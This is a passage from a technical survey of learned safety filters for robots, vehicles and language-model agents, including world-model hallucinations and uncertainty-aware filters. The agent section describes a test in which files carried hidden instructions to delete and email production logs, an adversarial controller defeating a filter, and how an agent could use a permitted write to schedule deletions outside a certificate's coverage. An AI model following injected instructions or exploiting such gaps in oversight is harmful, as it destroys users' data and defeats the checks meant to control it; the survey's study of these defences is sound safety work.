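The predictions have to be good over the whole sequence. Kim and colleagues recorded predictions for a robot arm pouring rice from an opaque bottle, with intervention turned off. In 50 trials, a world model trained only on camera images gave a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the 16-step blocks that caused a spill. A shield with a threshold of 0.2 would have let all of these blocks through. A later section explains what the images didn't show.

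### A critic that has only watched the fallback

In the usual training procedure, the critic learns from few nominal actions because its imagined training runs follow the fallback policy. A fallback policy trained only to avoid spills may never learn to grasp the bag. The critic then has plenty of data on keeping away from the bag but hardly any on dragging or lifting it, the actions the nominal policy will propose.

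This does little harm in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the critic only has to help improve the actor, and engineers discard it after training. A safety filter, however, keeps using the critic. A barrier filter depends on it most, because it has to rank many actions near the nominal one rather than classify a single action as safe or unsafe.

LatentCBF takes half of its training data from the nominal policy's behaviour. On the real arm, each imagined run lasts eight steps and follows either a block of actions from the nominal policy or the current fallback, with equal probability. LatentCBF stores each action with the next one from the same policy. If the training target uses that stored next action, a nominal action's score partly reflects what happens when the nominal policy continues, which makes the score more pessimistic than the definition of Q.

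The method assumes that the nominal policy is available during training and does not change. An engineer who installs a very different task policy may have to retrain the critic, so the filter loses some of the independence that makes safety filters attractive.

LatentCBF combines this critic with the barrier rule and the smooth margin described in the previous section.

### What LatentCBF achieved

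A simulated Dubins car had to drive past two round obstacles using images. Its nominal policy, trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations, avoided a collision in only 41% of runs. Each cell below gives the average size of the filter's changes to the steering command, followed by the share of 100 runs without a collision.

| Rule | Classifier as margin | Smooth margin |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1.5 / 97% | 2.0 / 100% |
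| Barrier | 1.3 / 97% | 1.1 / 100% |

The paper's figure of 45% smoother interventions is the drop in average correction from 2.0 to 1.1. But the smooth margin made the switch's corrections larger, and the reduction is 27% when compared with the switch that used a plain classifier. The figure also measures the size of the corrections rather than how steadily they change over time, and it excludes steps on which the filter did nothing. A filter that makes many small corrections therefore scores better than one that makes a few large ones. This may explain why raising α made the corrections larger overall in the racing simulator, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.95 reduced LatentCBF's average correction from 1.3 to 1.1.

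On the real arm, the team first replayed a fixed diagonal lift from the closed end of the bag. Without a filter, this motion always spilled sweets. The switch prevented most of the motion, while LatentCBF removed only the upward part and let the arm slide the bag along the table. With a version whose critic was not trained on nominal behaviour, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

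The main test used a policy trained on 215 demonstrations of picking up the bag, some of them deliberately unsafe. The team chose three starting positions and ran 20 trials from each. The table gives the number of safe lifts.

| Filter | Start where the policy acts unsafely | Start where it acts safely | Start where it varies | All 60 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 3 | 23 lifts, 37 spills |
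| Switch, smooth margin | 2 | 20 | 1 | 23 lifts, 37 stalls |
| Barrier, classifier margin | 0 | 20 | 3 | 23 lifts, 37 stalls |
| LatentCBF | 20 | 20 | 8 | 48 lifts, 12 stalls |

Safe task success reportedly rose from 38% to 80%. The switch prevented every spill, but the arm stalled as often as it had spilled without a filter. The barrier rule did no better until the team combined it with the smooth margin. The test included no version trained without the mixed data, so the only evidence for mixing comes from the fixed lift.

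Most of the improvement over the switch came from one starting position, where safe lifts rose from 2 to 20. LatentCBF still stalled in 12 of 20 trials from the position where the policy's behaviour varied. No filter spilled anything in 60 trials, which is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

### Chattering and delay

A switch can flip back and forth at its threshold, which is called chattering. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes a cycle in which the filter pushes the system away from the boundary, the nominal controller moves it back towards the boundary, and the filter intervenes again. The rapid changes can also undermine the filter's predictions, because engineers rarely include such fast inputs when they fit the model. A second, higher threshold for handing control back would slow the cycle, but would keep the fallback active for longer.

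Oh, Nguyen and colleagues saw severe chattering on a simulated four-legged robot that an adversary pushed with forces of up to 50 newtons. In 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 16% of the time without a filter, 38% with a switch and 100% with the barrier rule. The switch also kept the robot from making much progress. However, the switch's threshold was zero, which left no margin for errors in the critic, so a switch with a positive ε would have been a fairer comparison.

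A filter can also fail because of the delay between updates. If the current state's value is positive, the filter lets the nominal action run until the next update, and by then the system may be in the unsafe set. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) computes every state from which the worst possible action and disturbance could reach the unsafe set within one control interval, and switches to the safety controller in those states. This restores the safety guarantee if the equations of motion are exact.

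A latent filter has no such equations, so its designer has to set the threshold ε high enough to cover the delay. Suppose the value can fall by at most 3 per second. A filter that checks the current state 15 times a second needs a threshold of at least 0.2, or 0.5 if processing the images takes another tenth of a second. Scoring the proposed action instead accounts for the control interval, because it evaluates one step ahead, but it doesn't account for the age of the image. Neither method allows for errors in the critic. Later sections describe how to calibrate the threshold for those errors, and how Cao and Bansal make a filter more cautious while it runs if the world model has been predicting badly.

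### Searching for the critic's mistakes

A barrier filter's search can select an action that the critic has overrated, much as the maximum in the safety Bellman equation can during training. If the nominal action is dangerous, many nearby actions are too. Among 2,000 unsafe candidates, a critic that wrongly rates 1% as safe would leave the filter with about 20 unsafe actions that look safe.

In the racing simulator, Lidard and colleagues got unsatisfactory safety results when they searched the whole action space with the learned critic. They therefore tested 2,000 candidates on the straight line between the driver's action and the fallback's, and drivers using this version had almost no failures. One end of that line is the fallback's action, which training has repeatedly tested. LatentCBF similarly draws most of its 7,600 candidates from blends of the nominal action, the fallback action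 and standing still.

The restriction can rule out good corrections. If a driver passes an obstacle slightly too close on the left and the fallback would pass it on the right, the blends in between may steer into it. A slightly sharper left turn would be safe and closer to what the driver wanted, but it is not one of these blends.

### A policy that cannot resume

After an override, the nominal policy has to continue from a situation that its own actions did not produce. A person can usually do this, but a policy that imitates demonstrations may fail because the demonstrations rarely show what to do there. Nakamura and colleagues attribute some of LatentCBF's stalls to this problem.

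Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, used a hand-built collision filter to measure the effect separately from any errors in a learned critic. An arm controlled by π0.5 had to put a sponge into a basket with an obstacle in the way. Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 20 runs, though it finished the task in 6 of them. With the filter, it never hit the obstacle but finished the task only once.

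The team addressed this by replacing the policy's 150 ordinary training demonstrations with 150 that reached the goal along varied paths, with no obstacle in the way. The filtered arm then finished 13 of 20 runs. It finished 15 when the demonstrations instead showed people steering around obstacles. Both policies still needed the filter, since without it they avoided collisions in only 80% and 65% of runs.

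Another option is to keep the robot on its planned path and change only its speed. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) brakes the robot along its path whenever a collision is possible. The policy's inputs exclude velocity so that slowing down does not make them differ from the training data. In three simulated tasks with a moving object on the table, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs without a filter, 69% with this filter and 4% with a barrier filter that enforced the same constraint.

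Braking suits obstacles that move away, but if the obstacle stays, the arm waits in front of it indefinitely. For the open bag, slowing down would not correct a grasp at the wrong end. LatentCBF completed the lift from that grasp only because it could change the path.

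## Filters on legged robots, vehicles and language-model agents

Filters for legged robots and vehicles depend more than filters for robot arms on a fallback policy that actively recovers. A robot arm that brakes usually stays where it is, but a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride can fall, and a car on ice keeps sliding. The designers of these filters also tend to have tools that those of the bag filter lacked, such as a good simulator or a sensor that measures the distance to an obstacle.

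### Walking robots and an imagined opponent

Earlier safety filters for legged robots used simplified equations that hold only near a steady gait. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built one that uses the full motion of a four-legged robot, with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands.

Two policies train against each other in a physics simulator. One, which becomes the fallback, tries to bring the robot to a stable stance. The other, the adversary, pushes the torso with up to 50 newtons to make the robot fail, meaning that some part other than a foot touches the ground. Both learn from one critic, which is trained with the 2021 reach-avoid recursion and takes the push as an extra input. The fallback tries to raise the critic's score and the adversary to lower it.

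At run time, the filter simulates what happens from the robot's current state. The simulated robot takes the proposed action once and then follows the fallback while the adversary keeps pushing it. If the simulated robot reaches the stance in time without failing, the real robot may take the action. Success against the worst possible adversary would guarantee success against all others, so one simulation would be enough, but a trained adversary only approximates the worst one.

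The team tested the filter on a Spirit S40 robot while people tugged at it, and on uneven ground, which the training had not included. The second column is for a filter that used only a learned critic's score.

| Test | Gameplay filter | Critic only | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tugging, runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugging, tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
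| Uneven ground, runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the comparison is rough because nobody can repeat a tug exactly. On uneven ground, successful runs took 2.5 times as long with the gameplay filter as without one. On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the filter completed 8 of 10 runs without a fall, compared with 7 for the manufacturer's own walking controller.

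Training against the adversary improved the fallback policy. A policy trained with random pushes failed at 43 newtons in its weakest direction, while the one trained against the adversary withstood at least 100 newtons in every direction tested. Random pushes rarely include the worst one, and the chance that they do falls as the number of ways to push grows.

The stance also mattered, because fallbacks trained only to avoid failure overreacted and flipped the robot over before anyone had pulled it. In simulation, a monitor that required the robot to reach the stance prevented every failure, however short its look-ahead. A monitor that only checked for falls did worse than no filter when its look-ahead was short, because it counted a match that ended just before a fall as a win.

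Later work changes the opponent or the goal. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a newer training method, *MAGICS* (2024), to protect a robot from an opposing player in a game. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 has to jump a 25-centimetre gap. An ordinary reach-avoid filter often got it across but left it prone to falling on landing, because the filter's value function measures only whether the robot arrives. The new filter also requires the robot to stay safe afterwards.

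### A humanoid that walks around a bin

The gameplay filter needs an accurate estimate of the robot's state and has no information about obstacles. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) presents a filter for the Unitree G1 that uses a camera, a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) or both. This filter controls the robot, whereas the λ-Reachability critics described earlier only scored recordings of it.

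The filter changes the commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. An existing walking controller converts these commands into joint movements, so the filter doesn't have to model balance.

Li first builds the latent state offline from the features of frozen, pre-trained image and LiDAR networks and measurements from the robot's body, and can also train a world model to predict the next latent states. Li then trains the critic and the fallback online in a simulator, inside a laboratory scene reconstructed from video, with up to two blue bins as obstacles. The bag filter's critic was trained in its world model, but here the world model is used only to predict one step ahead at run time.

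The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 metre. LiDAR supplies this distance during training, even for the version that later uses only camera images.

Before the final tests, Li fine-tuned the critic and the fallback on the 157 recorded runs of the real robot. The tests on the real robot used ten fixed layouts with a bin close to the robot's path. Each table cell lists successes, then collisions, for the versions without a world model.

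| Sensors | Simulation | Real robot, before fine-tuning | Real robot, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55% / 49% | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| Camera | 72% / 30% | 2 / 8 | 4 / 5 |
| LiDAR | 79% / 20% | 5 / 3 | 7 / 1 |
| Both | 79% / 18% | 6 / 2 | 8 / 1 |

Some of the simulation figures contain a small error. The success and collision rates without a filter add up to 104%, although a run with a collision cannot count as a success.

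The camera version's performance dropped the most on the real robot, probably because real images differ from rendered ones more than real distances differ from simulated ones. Li concludes that combining the sensors works best, but after fine-tuning the combination beat LiDAR alone by only one run. One collision in ten runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 45%. The world model made little difference. It gave the fine-tuned camera version one more success and one fewer collision, and did not change the real-robot results of the other two fine-tuned versions.

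Even with the best filter, the robot's closest approach to the centre of the bin averaged 0.68 metres. In a typical run it therefore crossed the 1-metre limit and entered the failure set that the critic had learned to avoid. The limit served as a buffer against contact. The robot could still continue after an override, because its nominal controller recalculates the route from the robot's current position.

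### Cars on a slippery road

Jiang and colleagues trained their critic on real driving instead of simulation. Five professional test drivers made more than 300 runs towards a stationary obstacle in a production car. Adding mirrored and shifted copies brought the dataset to about 4.4 million transitions. About 35% of the trajectories contained a collision.

The definition of failure comes from two formulas. One measures the gap between two rectangles that stand for the car and the obstacle. The other uses a tyre model to measure how far the car is from spinning out of control. After scaling, and with positive values as safe, the margin is

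ℓ = −(1/κ) · log(e^(−κ·gap) + e^(−κ·stability))

where κ sets how sharply the formula follows the smaller of the two. The result is always slightly below that smaller value, so the approximation errs towards caution.

The critic receives six measured variables describing the car's motion and the obstacle's relative position and heading. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the critic's boundary with an exact solution, but its shape is plausible because the unsafe region in front of the obstacle grows as the speed rises from 10 to 15 metres per second. Over the same range, the braking distance on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3 grows from about 17 to 38 metres.

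This critic supplies a cost while a steering policy trains in a simulator. The cost is zero in states with a safe value and rises to 1 as the value becomes more negative. The trained policy then drives without a filter.

In simulation, all ten policies trained with a cost based on the safety value avoided the obstacle, as did all ten trained with a cost based only on the current margin. All ten safety-value policies then returned to their lane and reached the target, compared with seven of the current-margin policies. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance.

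The team then drove the real car at about 15 metres per second on a slippery surface with its stability control switched off. In the reported comparison, the learned policy and a conventional planner both avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy was smoother. Its turning rate peaked at 15.5 degrees per second, compared with 32.1 for the planner, and its steering angle peaked at about 5 degrees, compared with 11.

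### A shopping cart that is already lost

A shopping agent has a budget of $50 and time to remove five items from an overfull cart before checkout. If it removes the cheap items first, the cart may enter the unsafe set before anything has been paid for, because the remaining removals can no longer bring the total under the budget.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that many harms caused by language-model agents build up in this way. Most guardrails for such agents classify text and refuse to continue if it looks harmful. They tend to react late, and refusing does not help an agent that is steering a car towards an obstacle.

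The paper treats the agent's task as a dynamical system. The latent state encodes the recent history of observations and actions, up to the limit of the model's context window. An action is a complete response, which changes the world through a website, a vehicle or a person. The margin measures the response's outcome rather than its wording. In a shopping task, for example, it can be the budget minus the cart total. With these definitions, the safety Bellman equation applies as before.

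The filter, ReGuard, is a language model with 1 billion parameters. Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned it so that its score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) serves as a Q-value. The environment does not change while the model writes, so training applies the discount only at the end of each answer. To keep its text readable, ReGuard chooses only among tokens that are likely under the original model. The usual method, penalising departures from the original model, would shift the Q-values so that zero no longer separated safe from unsafe.

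In the first test, a Dubins-like car had to pass two obstacles, with the scene described in text and three steering options. ReGuard's fallback reached the goal safely from 77.3% of starts, compared with 85.2% for a policy trained on the exact state and 39.5% for GPT-5, which was prompted to act as the filter with minimal reasoning. The GPT-5 result is from 2025 and is weak evidence about current models.

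ReGuard's monitor was much weaker than its fallback. It flagged only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover, and would have let the rest through. The monitor's reported F1 score of 0.99 measures agreement with the exact-state filter's assessment of what is possible, rather than with what ReGuard's fallback can do.

The same ReGuard filter gave three language models of different sizes higher success rates than a retrained version of LlamaGuard, a widely used text classifier. The retrained classifier predicted only whether the next action would cause a failure. Adding a good fallback hardly helped, because the classifier's warnings came too late.

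In the shopping test, ReGuard kept 7 of 8 carts within budget, compared with 5 for the model it was built from and 7 for GPT-4o, which had no additional training.

In the third test, the filter could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The filter's prompt included the correct steering action, so it only had to persuade the driver to take it. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% with an ordinary driver, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with one who listened only to urgent warnings. For the second driver, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its advice in capitals.

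### A certificate for tool calls

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use no neural critic. An engineer reduces the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has write access and whether someone has confirmed the change. The method estimates from logs how each tool call changes these facts. It then computes the highest probability of harm within k calls:

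R_k(s) = max over permitted a, and over plausible P, of Σ P(s′) R_{k−1}(s′)

R is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has halted. P gives the probabilities of the next state s′, and "plausible" means consistent with the logs at a chosen confidence level. If the logs contain too few examples of a call, every outcome on the engineer's list counts as plausible. The method keeps forbidding calls until the bound falls within the risk budget. The bound then holds, at the chosen confidence level, for any agent that uses only permitted calls.

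The test used a simulated file system and logs from a scripted agent that had never done harm. Seven controllers, six of them based on small language models, then ran 150 episodes each. In 39 of each controller's episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. None of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm with the filter, compared with as many as 84.7% of a single controller's episodes without it.

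For one model, the filter also raised task success from 3.3% to 38.7%, because when the filter blocked a call, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. When a filter treated the estimated probabilities as exact, it certified zero risk, but an adversarial controller caused harm every time.

### Where the analogy strains

The distinction between present and inevitable failure carries over well to language-model agents, and so does the separation of filter and controller. The state is harder to define. A car's position, speed and heading largely determine what it can do next, but no short list of variables is known to do this for a conversation. Baheri and Wei prove that if older history still affects the next state by up to η, their bound rises by at most Tη/2 over T calls. In the file system, the largest effect they measured was 0.08, which could be due to chance. A real effect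 of that size could raise the bound by as much as 40 percentage points over ten calls, when the risk budget is 5%.

Disturbances are also harder to bound. An engineer can set a bound of 50 newtons on pushes to a robot, but a hostile web page has no comparable measure of strength. Baheri and Wei avoid the problem with a certificate that covers every choice the agent could make, provided that the facts and call types record everything relevant. A capable agent might use a permitted write to create a script that deletes files later, and the certificate would not cover this unless the engineer had thought of it.

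The two papers also disagree about whether halting is safe. Baheri and Wei assume that it is safe from every state where harm has not yet occurred, while Pandya and colleagues start from cases where it is unsafe. Halting an agent before it deletes a file is usually fine, but halting it halfway through moving a database may not be.

### What engineers still supply

The table compares these systems with the bag filter, which has neither written equations of motion nor a written definition of failure.

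| System | Source of the dynamics | Definition of failure | Input when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | Physics simulator, also at run time | Contact by any part except a foot | Estimated robot state |
| Humanoid filter | Simulator, then recorded runs | Measured distance below 1 metre | Camera, LiDAR, body sensors |
| Vehicle critic | Recorded driving | Formulas for gap and stability | None, used only in training |
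| ReGuard | Simulator | Distance or budget formula | Text |
| Tool-call filter | Logs and a list of possible outcomes | Yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer | The same facts |
| Bag filter | World model learned from recordings | Labelled images | Camera images, arm pose |

Only the bag filter fully meets both parts of the description. The vehicle critic and the tool-call filter learn their dynamics from records, although the steering policy trained with the vehicle critic needed a simulator. None of the five systems in this section learns its definition of failure. Where a sensor can measure a distance or a program can total the prices in a shopping cart, a formula takes less work than labels and is more reliable, but it covers only the failure it describes. For example, the humanoid's margin doesn't include balance, so a command that avoids the bin but topples the robot would count as safe.

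## When the world model imagines the wrong future

Nakamura and colleagues' filter sometimes failed to keep blocks from toppling, and they attributed most of these failures to wrong predictions by the world model. Seo and colleagues give an example of such a prediction. Their Dubins car has to avoid a grey disc and a purple rectangle, but it never enters the rectangle in the training recordings. When the world model imagines steering the car into the rectangle, the predicted images look normal until the car crosses the edge, then show it jumping to a safe place outside.

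Researchers call predictions like this hallucinations because they look plausible but do not match what would really happen. The failure classifier cannot correct the mistake because it receives an imagined scene with the car in a safe place, and it correctly scores that scene as safe.

### Why the maximum finds these mistakes

A world model can predict failures that would not happen and escapes that do not exist. The safety Bellman equation takes the maximum value over actions, so when a false failure lowers the value of one action, the maximum usually selects another. But a false escape raises an action's value, which causes the maximum to select that action.

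The invented twist of the wrist in an earlier section was a similar error, but it involved only the critic's estimate of the value of an untried action. Here the world model generates a complete imagined run that ends safely, so more training on imagined runs reinforces the mistake.

### Three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied these errors with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters and compared its predictions with the simulators. They distinguish three kinds of error:

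- In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder misrepresents the current scene. For example, it may give an unfamiliar maze the walls of a maze from the training data, so the prediction starts from the wrong place.
- In an action-ignoring hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. The test is to shuffle the actions between examples. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, the model is ignoring them.
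- In a scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens during the imagined run, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point. The car's jump out of the rectangle is of this kind.

A model whose predictions don't depend on actions is of little use to a safety filter. If a gentle lift and a sharp jerk lead to the same predicted future, they get the same value, and the filter has no basis for choosing between them.

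Hansen and Wang attribute all three kinds to gaps in the training data and propose three warning signs that need no labels. One is how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again. Another is how much the prediction still changes in the later steps of generation. The last is how much predictions differ between random seeds. They divide each measure by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three.

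On 9,000 held-out sequences, each measure had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with prediction quality. The measures also separated tasks with hallucinations from tasks without them. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because the amount of motion alone scored 0.93. Hansen and Wang count a scene as diverging if the prediction is no better than repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat in a slow scene. The correlation of 0.80 uses the same comparison, so motion may explain part of it too. The evidence for ignored actions is better, since motion alone scored only 0.80 there. These scores also rank whole tasks, whereas a filter needs a warning at a particular moment.

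*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) looks for errors in single predictions of DINO-WM, the type of world model behind the bag filter. It trains a separate network on real transitions to estimate how far a predicted state is from any state that could follow the current one. On two navigation tasks, the network detected hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 0.80. In long imagined runs, a fifth of the image patches accounted for more than 80% of the total error.

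The detector does not consider the action, which is a drawback for safety. If the model wrongly predicts that the sweets will stay in the bag after a sharp jerk, the detector can miss the error because the predicted state is possible after a gentler lift. Alrasheed and colleagues define this kind of error separately, as an incorrect action outcome. They also derived a detector for it, but it added little in their deterministic simulators.

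### Collecting data where the model is weak

If gaps in the data cause hallucinations, better data should reduce them. In Hansen and Wang's training set, the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest supplied 0.7%. Training the model further, with all tasks sampled equally, improved the accuracy of its imagined runs by an average of 0.88 decibels and made it more sensitive to actions.

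The researchers collected 50 runs for each of ten new tasks and fine-tuned the model on them. To choose what to record, a planner imagined many possible runs, scored them by one of the warning signs and carried out the one with the highest score. A controller that planned with the fine-tuned model reached a normalised task score of 0.325, compared with 0.276 without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on data from random actions gave 0.228, and data from experts or from people playing freely gave 0.362. Each score is based on only three episodes per task.

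Collecting data this way means deliberately sending the robot where its model is least reliable. That is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot handling an open bag of sweets would spill a lot of them. Hansen and Wang also note that their findings may not carry over to larger models or real robots. A safety filter therefore has to account for the gaps that remain in the model.

### Measuring disagreement

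UNISafe, the filter Seo and colleagues propose, is designed to detect these gaps and keep the robot away from them. It adds an ensemble of small networks, ten for the car and five for the robot arms, that each predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. They make similar predictions where data are plentiful but tend to disagree where data are missing.

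Simply measuring the spread of their predictions would mix epistemic uncertainty with randomness in the world. Each network therefore outputs a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance, and UNISafe computes the Jensen-Rényi divergence

u = H(average of the K distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

Here K is the number of networks and H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

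H(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the part due to randomness, as estimated by each network. The difference is the part caused by disagreement between the networks. With this choice of entropy, u has an exact formula for normal distributions, so no sampling is needed.

Take two networks that predict a single number, with means a distance d apart and the same standard deviation σ. The formula reduces to

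u = log[ 2 / (1 + exp(−d²/4σ²)) ]

When d = 1, u is only 0.12 if both networks predict a lot of noise (σ = 1). If both predict little noise (σ = 0.2), u is 0.69, the highest value possible with two networks. The variance of the two means is 0.25 in both cases, so it does not distinguish ordinary noise from a real conflict between the networks.

UNISafe measures the uncertainty of the transition (the state and action together). The predicted state alone would be a poor guide because the car is in a familiar place after it jumps out of the rectangle.

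### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

UNISafe sets its uncertainty threshold, written u* here, by conformal calibration on held-out runs. Because consecutive steps resemble each other, it treats each run as one example. For the block task described below, the score of a run is the level that 5% of its steps exceed. With 100 calibration runs, u* is the 96th smallest score. There is then at least a 95% probability that a new run of the same kind will have at most 5% of its steps above u*.

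This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't ensure that the filter will detect a given share of unfamiliar ones, because the calibration data contain none.

The threshold then enters the margin function:

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(u* − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose the imagined car has jumped to safety, so that ℓ = 0.8, but the uncertainty of the jump is 1.4 and the threshold is 1.0. With κ = 1, the new margin is −0.4, and the jump counts as a failure.

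UNISafe solves the safety Bellman equation with this new margin, so the value also turns negative in states from which the robot can no longer avoid an unfamiliar transition. The ordinary failure classifier still applies, so familiar failures count as well. Kang and colleagues, discussed earlier, applied the same idea to the density of recorded data.

Seo and colleagues compared several measures of uncertainty on a Dubins car that had to stay out of two strips of the map. None of the 1,000 training runs entered the strips, so the filter could identify them as dangerous only from the gap in the data.

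| Measure of uncertainty | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 4.9% | 6.9% | 96.7% |
| Variance of the means | 2.8% | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| Largest predicted noise | 11.9% | 21.5% | 79.0% |
| Density of state and action | 12.3% | 1.9% | 76.9% |
| Density of state alone | 43.8% | 0.7% | 64.0% |

The variance of the means missed fewer unsafe states than the divergence, but it rejected more safe ones. The density of the state alone did worst, as the car's jump would suggest. The threshold u* also matters a great deal. When it was only 0.3 higher, the divergence missed 56% of the unsafe states.

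How much UNISafe helps depends on what the recordings lack. In the experiment with a round obstacle, the recordings combined 1,000 expert runs that avoided the unsafe set with varying numbers of random runs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states, was as follows:

| Random runs added | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
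| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

When the data contained 50 random runs, the plain filter judged 30% of the unsafe states safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starts in which the car faced the obstacle, the fallback policy kept the car safe 82% of the time with UNISafe, up from 63% with the plain filter. With 500 random runs in the data, measuring uncertainty made no difference to accuracy, which supports Hansen and Wang's view that coverage is the underlying problem.

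The car experiments relied on information that a real robot would not have. A car that leaves the map is safe but unfamiliar to UNISafe, so the team used the car's true position to turn off the uncertainty penalty there.

### Block plucking

In the larger test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter supervised the same task policy from 1,000 starting positions.

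| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe, Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
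| UNISafe, largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe, density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

UNISafe with the divergence cut failures to 20%, about half the rate without a filter. The paper calls this the lowest failure rate, but the version that used the variance of the means had a rate of 18%, a difference within the noise of 1,000 runs. The variance version left 28% of the tasks unfinished, compared with 8% for the divergence version, so the divergence is still the better choice.

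CQL (conservative Q-learning) and COMBO are offline reinforcement learning methods that lower the critic's values for actions outside the data, much like the conservative critics described earlier. CQL learns only from recorded transitions, and COMBO applies the same penalty to imagined transitions. COMBO overrode more than half of the actions without preventing any failures overall. Seo and colleagues explain that the penalty shifts all the values, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. They had to choose a new threshold for each method from held-out data.

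Another option is to train the task policy to avoid uncertainty by subtracting u from its reward. A policy trained this way still failed in 63% of runs, and adding UNISafe reduced the failure rate to 26%. Unlike a negative margin, the penalty can always be outweighed by a large enough reward.

The plain latent filter sometimes increased failures. When the task policy was a diffusion policy trained on 200 safe demonstrations, the failure rate was 44% without a filter, 51% with the plain filter and 15% with UNISafe, though 28% of the tasks remained unfinished with UNISafe. In a harder version with different block sizes, weights and friction, the plain filter raised this policy's failure rate from 58% to 62%, while UNISafe lowered it to 31%. A likely reason for the increases is that the plain filter's fallback policy had learned actions that work only in the world model's predictions.

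### Jenga

The task on a real robot arm was to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The team recorded 720 runs for training, of which 480 succeeded, 90 ended in a collapse and 150 were random movements that never touched the tower. A person could then operate the arm freely, tilting and sliding blocks, while UNISafe corrected erratic movements.

The team replayed the commands from 50 runs that had ended in a collapse. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the plain filter, even though the plain filter used a more cautious intervention threshold (0.2 instead of 0.05). Because every recorded run led to a collapse, the test doesn't measure how often either filter would interfere with safe runs, and a filter that never let the arm move would have scored perfectly. The tower's layout was also the same each time.

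If even the fallback policy's action is too uncertain, UNISafe stops the robot so that a person can take over. In the Jenga task, a target block of a different colour did not trigger a stop, but a scene that looked very different from the training images did.

### When the ensemble agrees on the wrong answer

UNISafe relies on the predictors disagreeing when the model is wrong. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still mispredict a familiar transition. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this happens systematically in the recurrent state-space model, the type of world model UNISafe uses.

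Researchers trained world models on four simulated control tasks, including a walking and a hopping robot, and added an ensemble of five predictors. They chose the starting states on which the predictors disagreed least and most, then used the model to predict 50 steps from each. An extra network converted the predicted latent states into body positions, which the researchers compared with those from a simulator that carried out the same actions.

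The error in the predicted positions grew whether the starts were familiar or unfamiliar. Disagreement among the five predictors stayed low after familiar starts, and after unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same low level, even as the error kept growing. Berger and colleagues suggest that the imagined run gets pulled back into well-known regions of the latent space. For example, a robot that should be falling over may instead recover in the imagined run and walk on normally, and all five predictors make similar predictions about normal walking.

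The model also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. Much of the training data shows good behaviour, so things tend to go well in the familiar regions. A safety value learned from the model's predictions would probably be too high for the same reason, although the study tested rewards, not a safety filter. Berger and colleagues describe the pull towards familiar regions as an observation, not yet a definitive finding.

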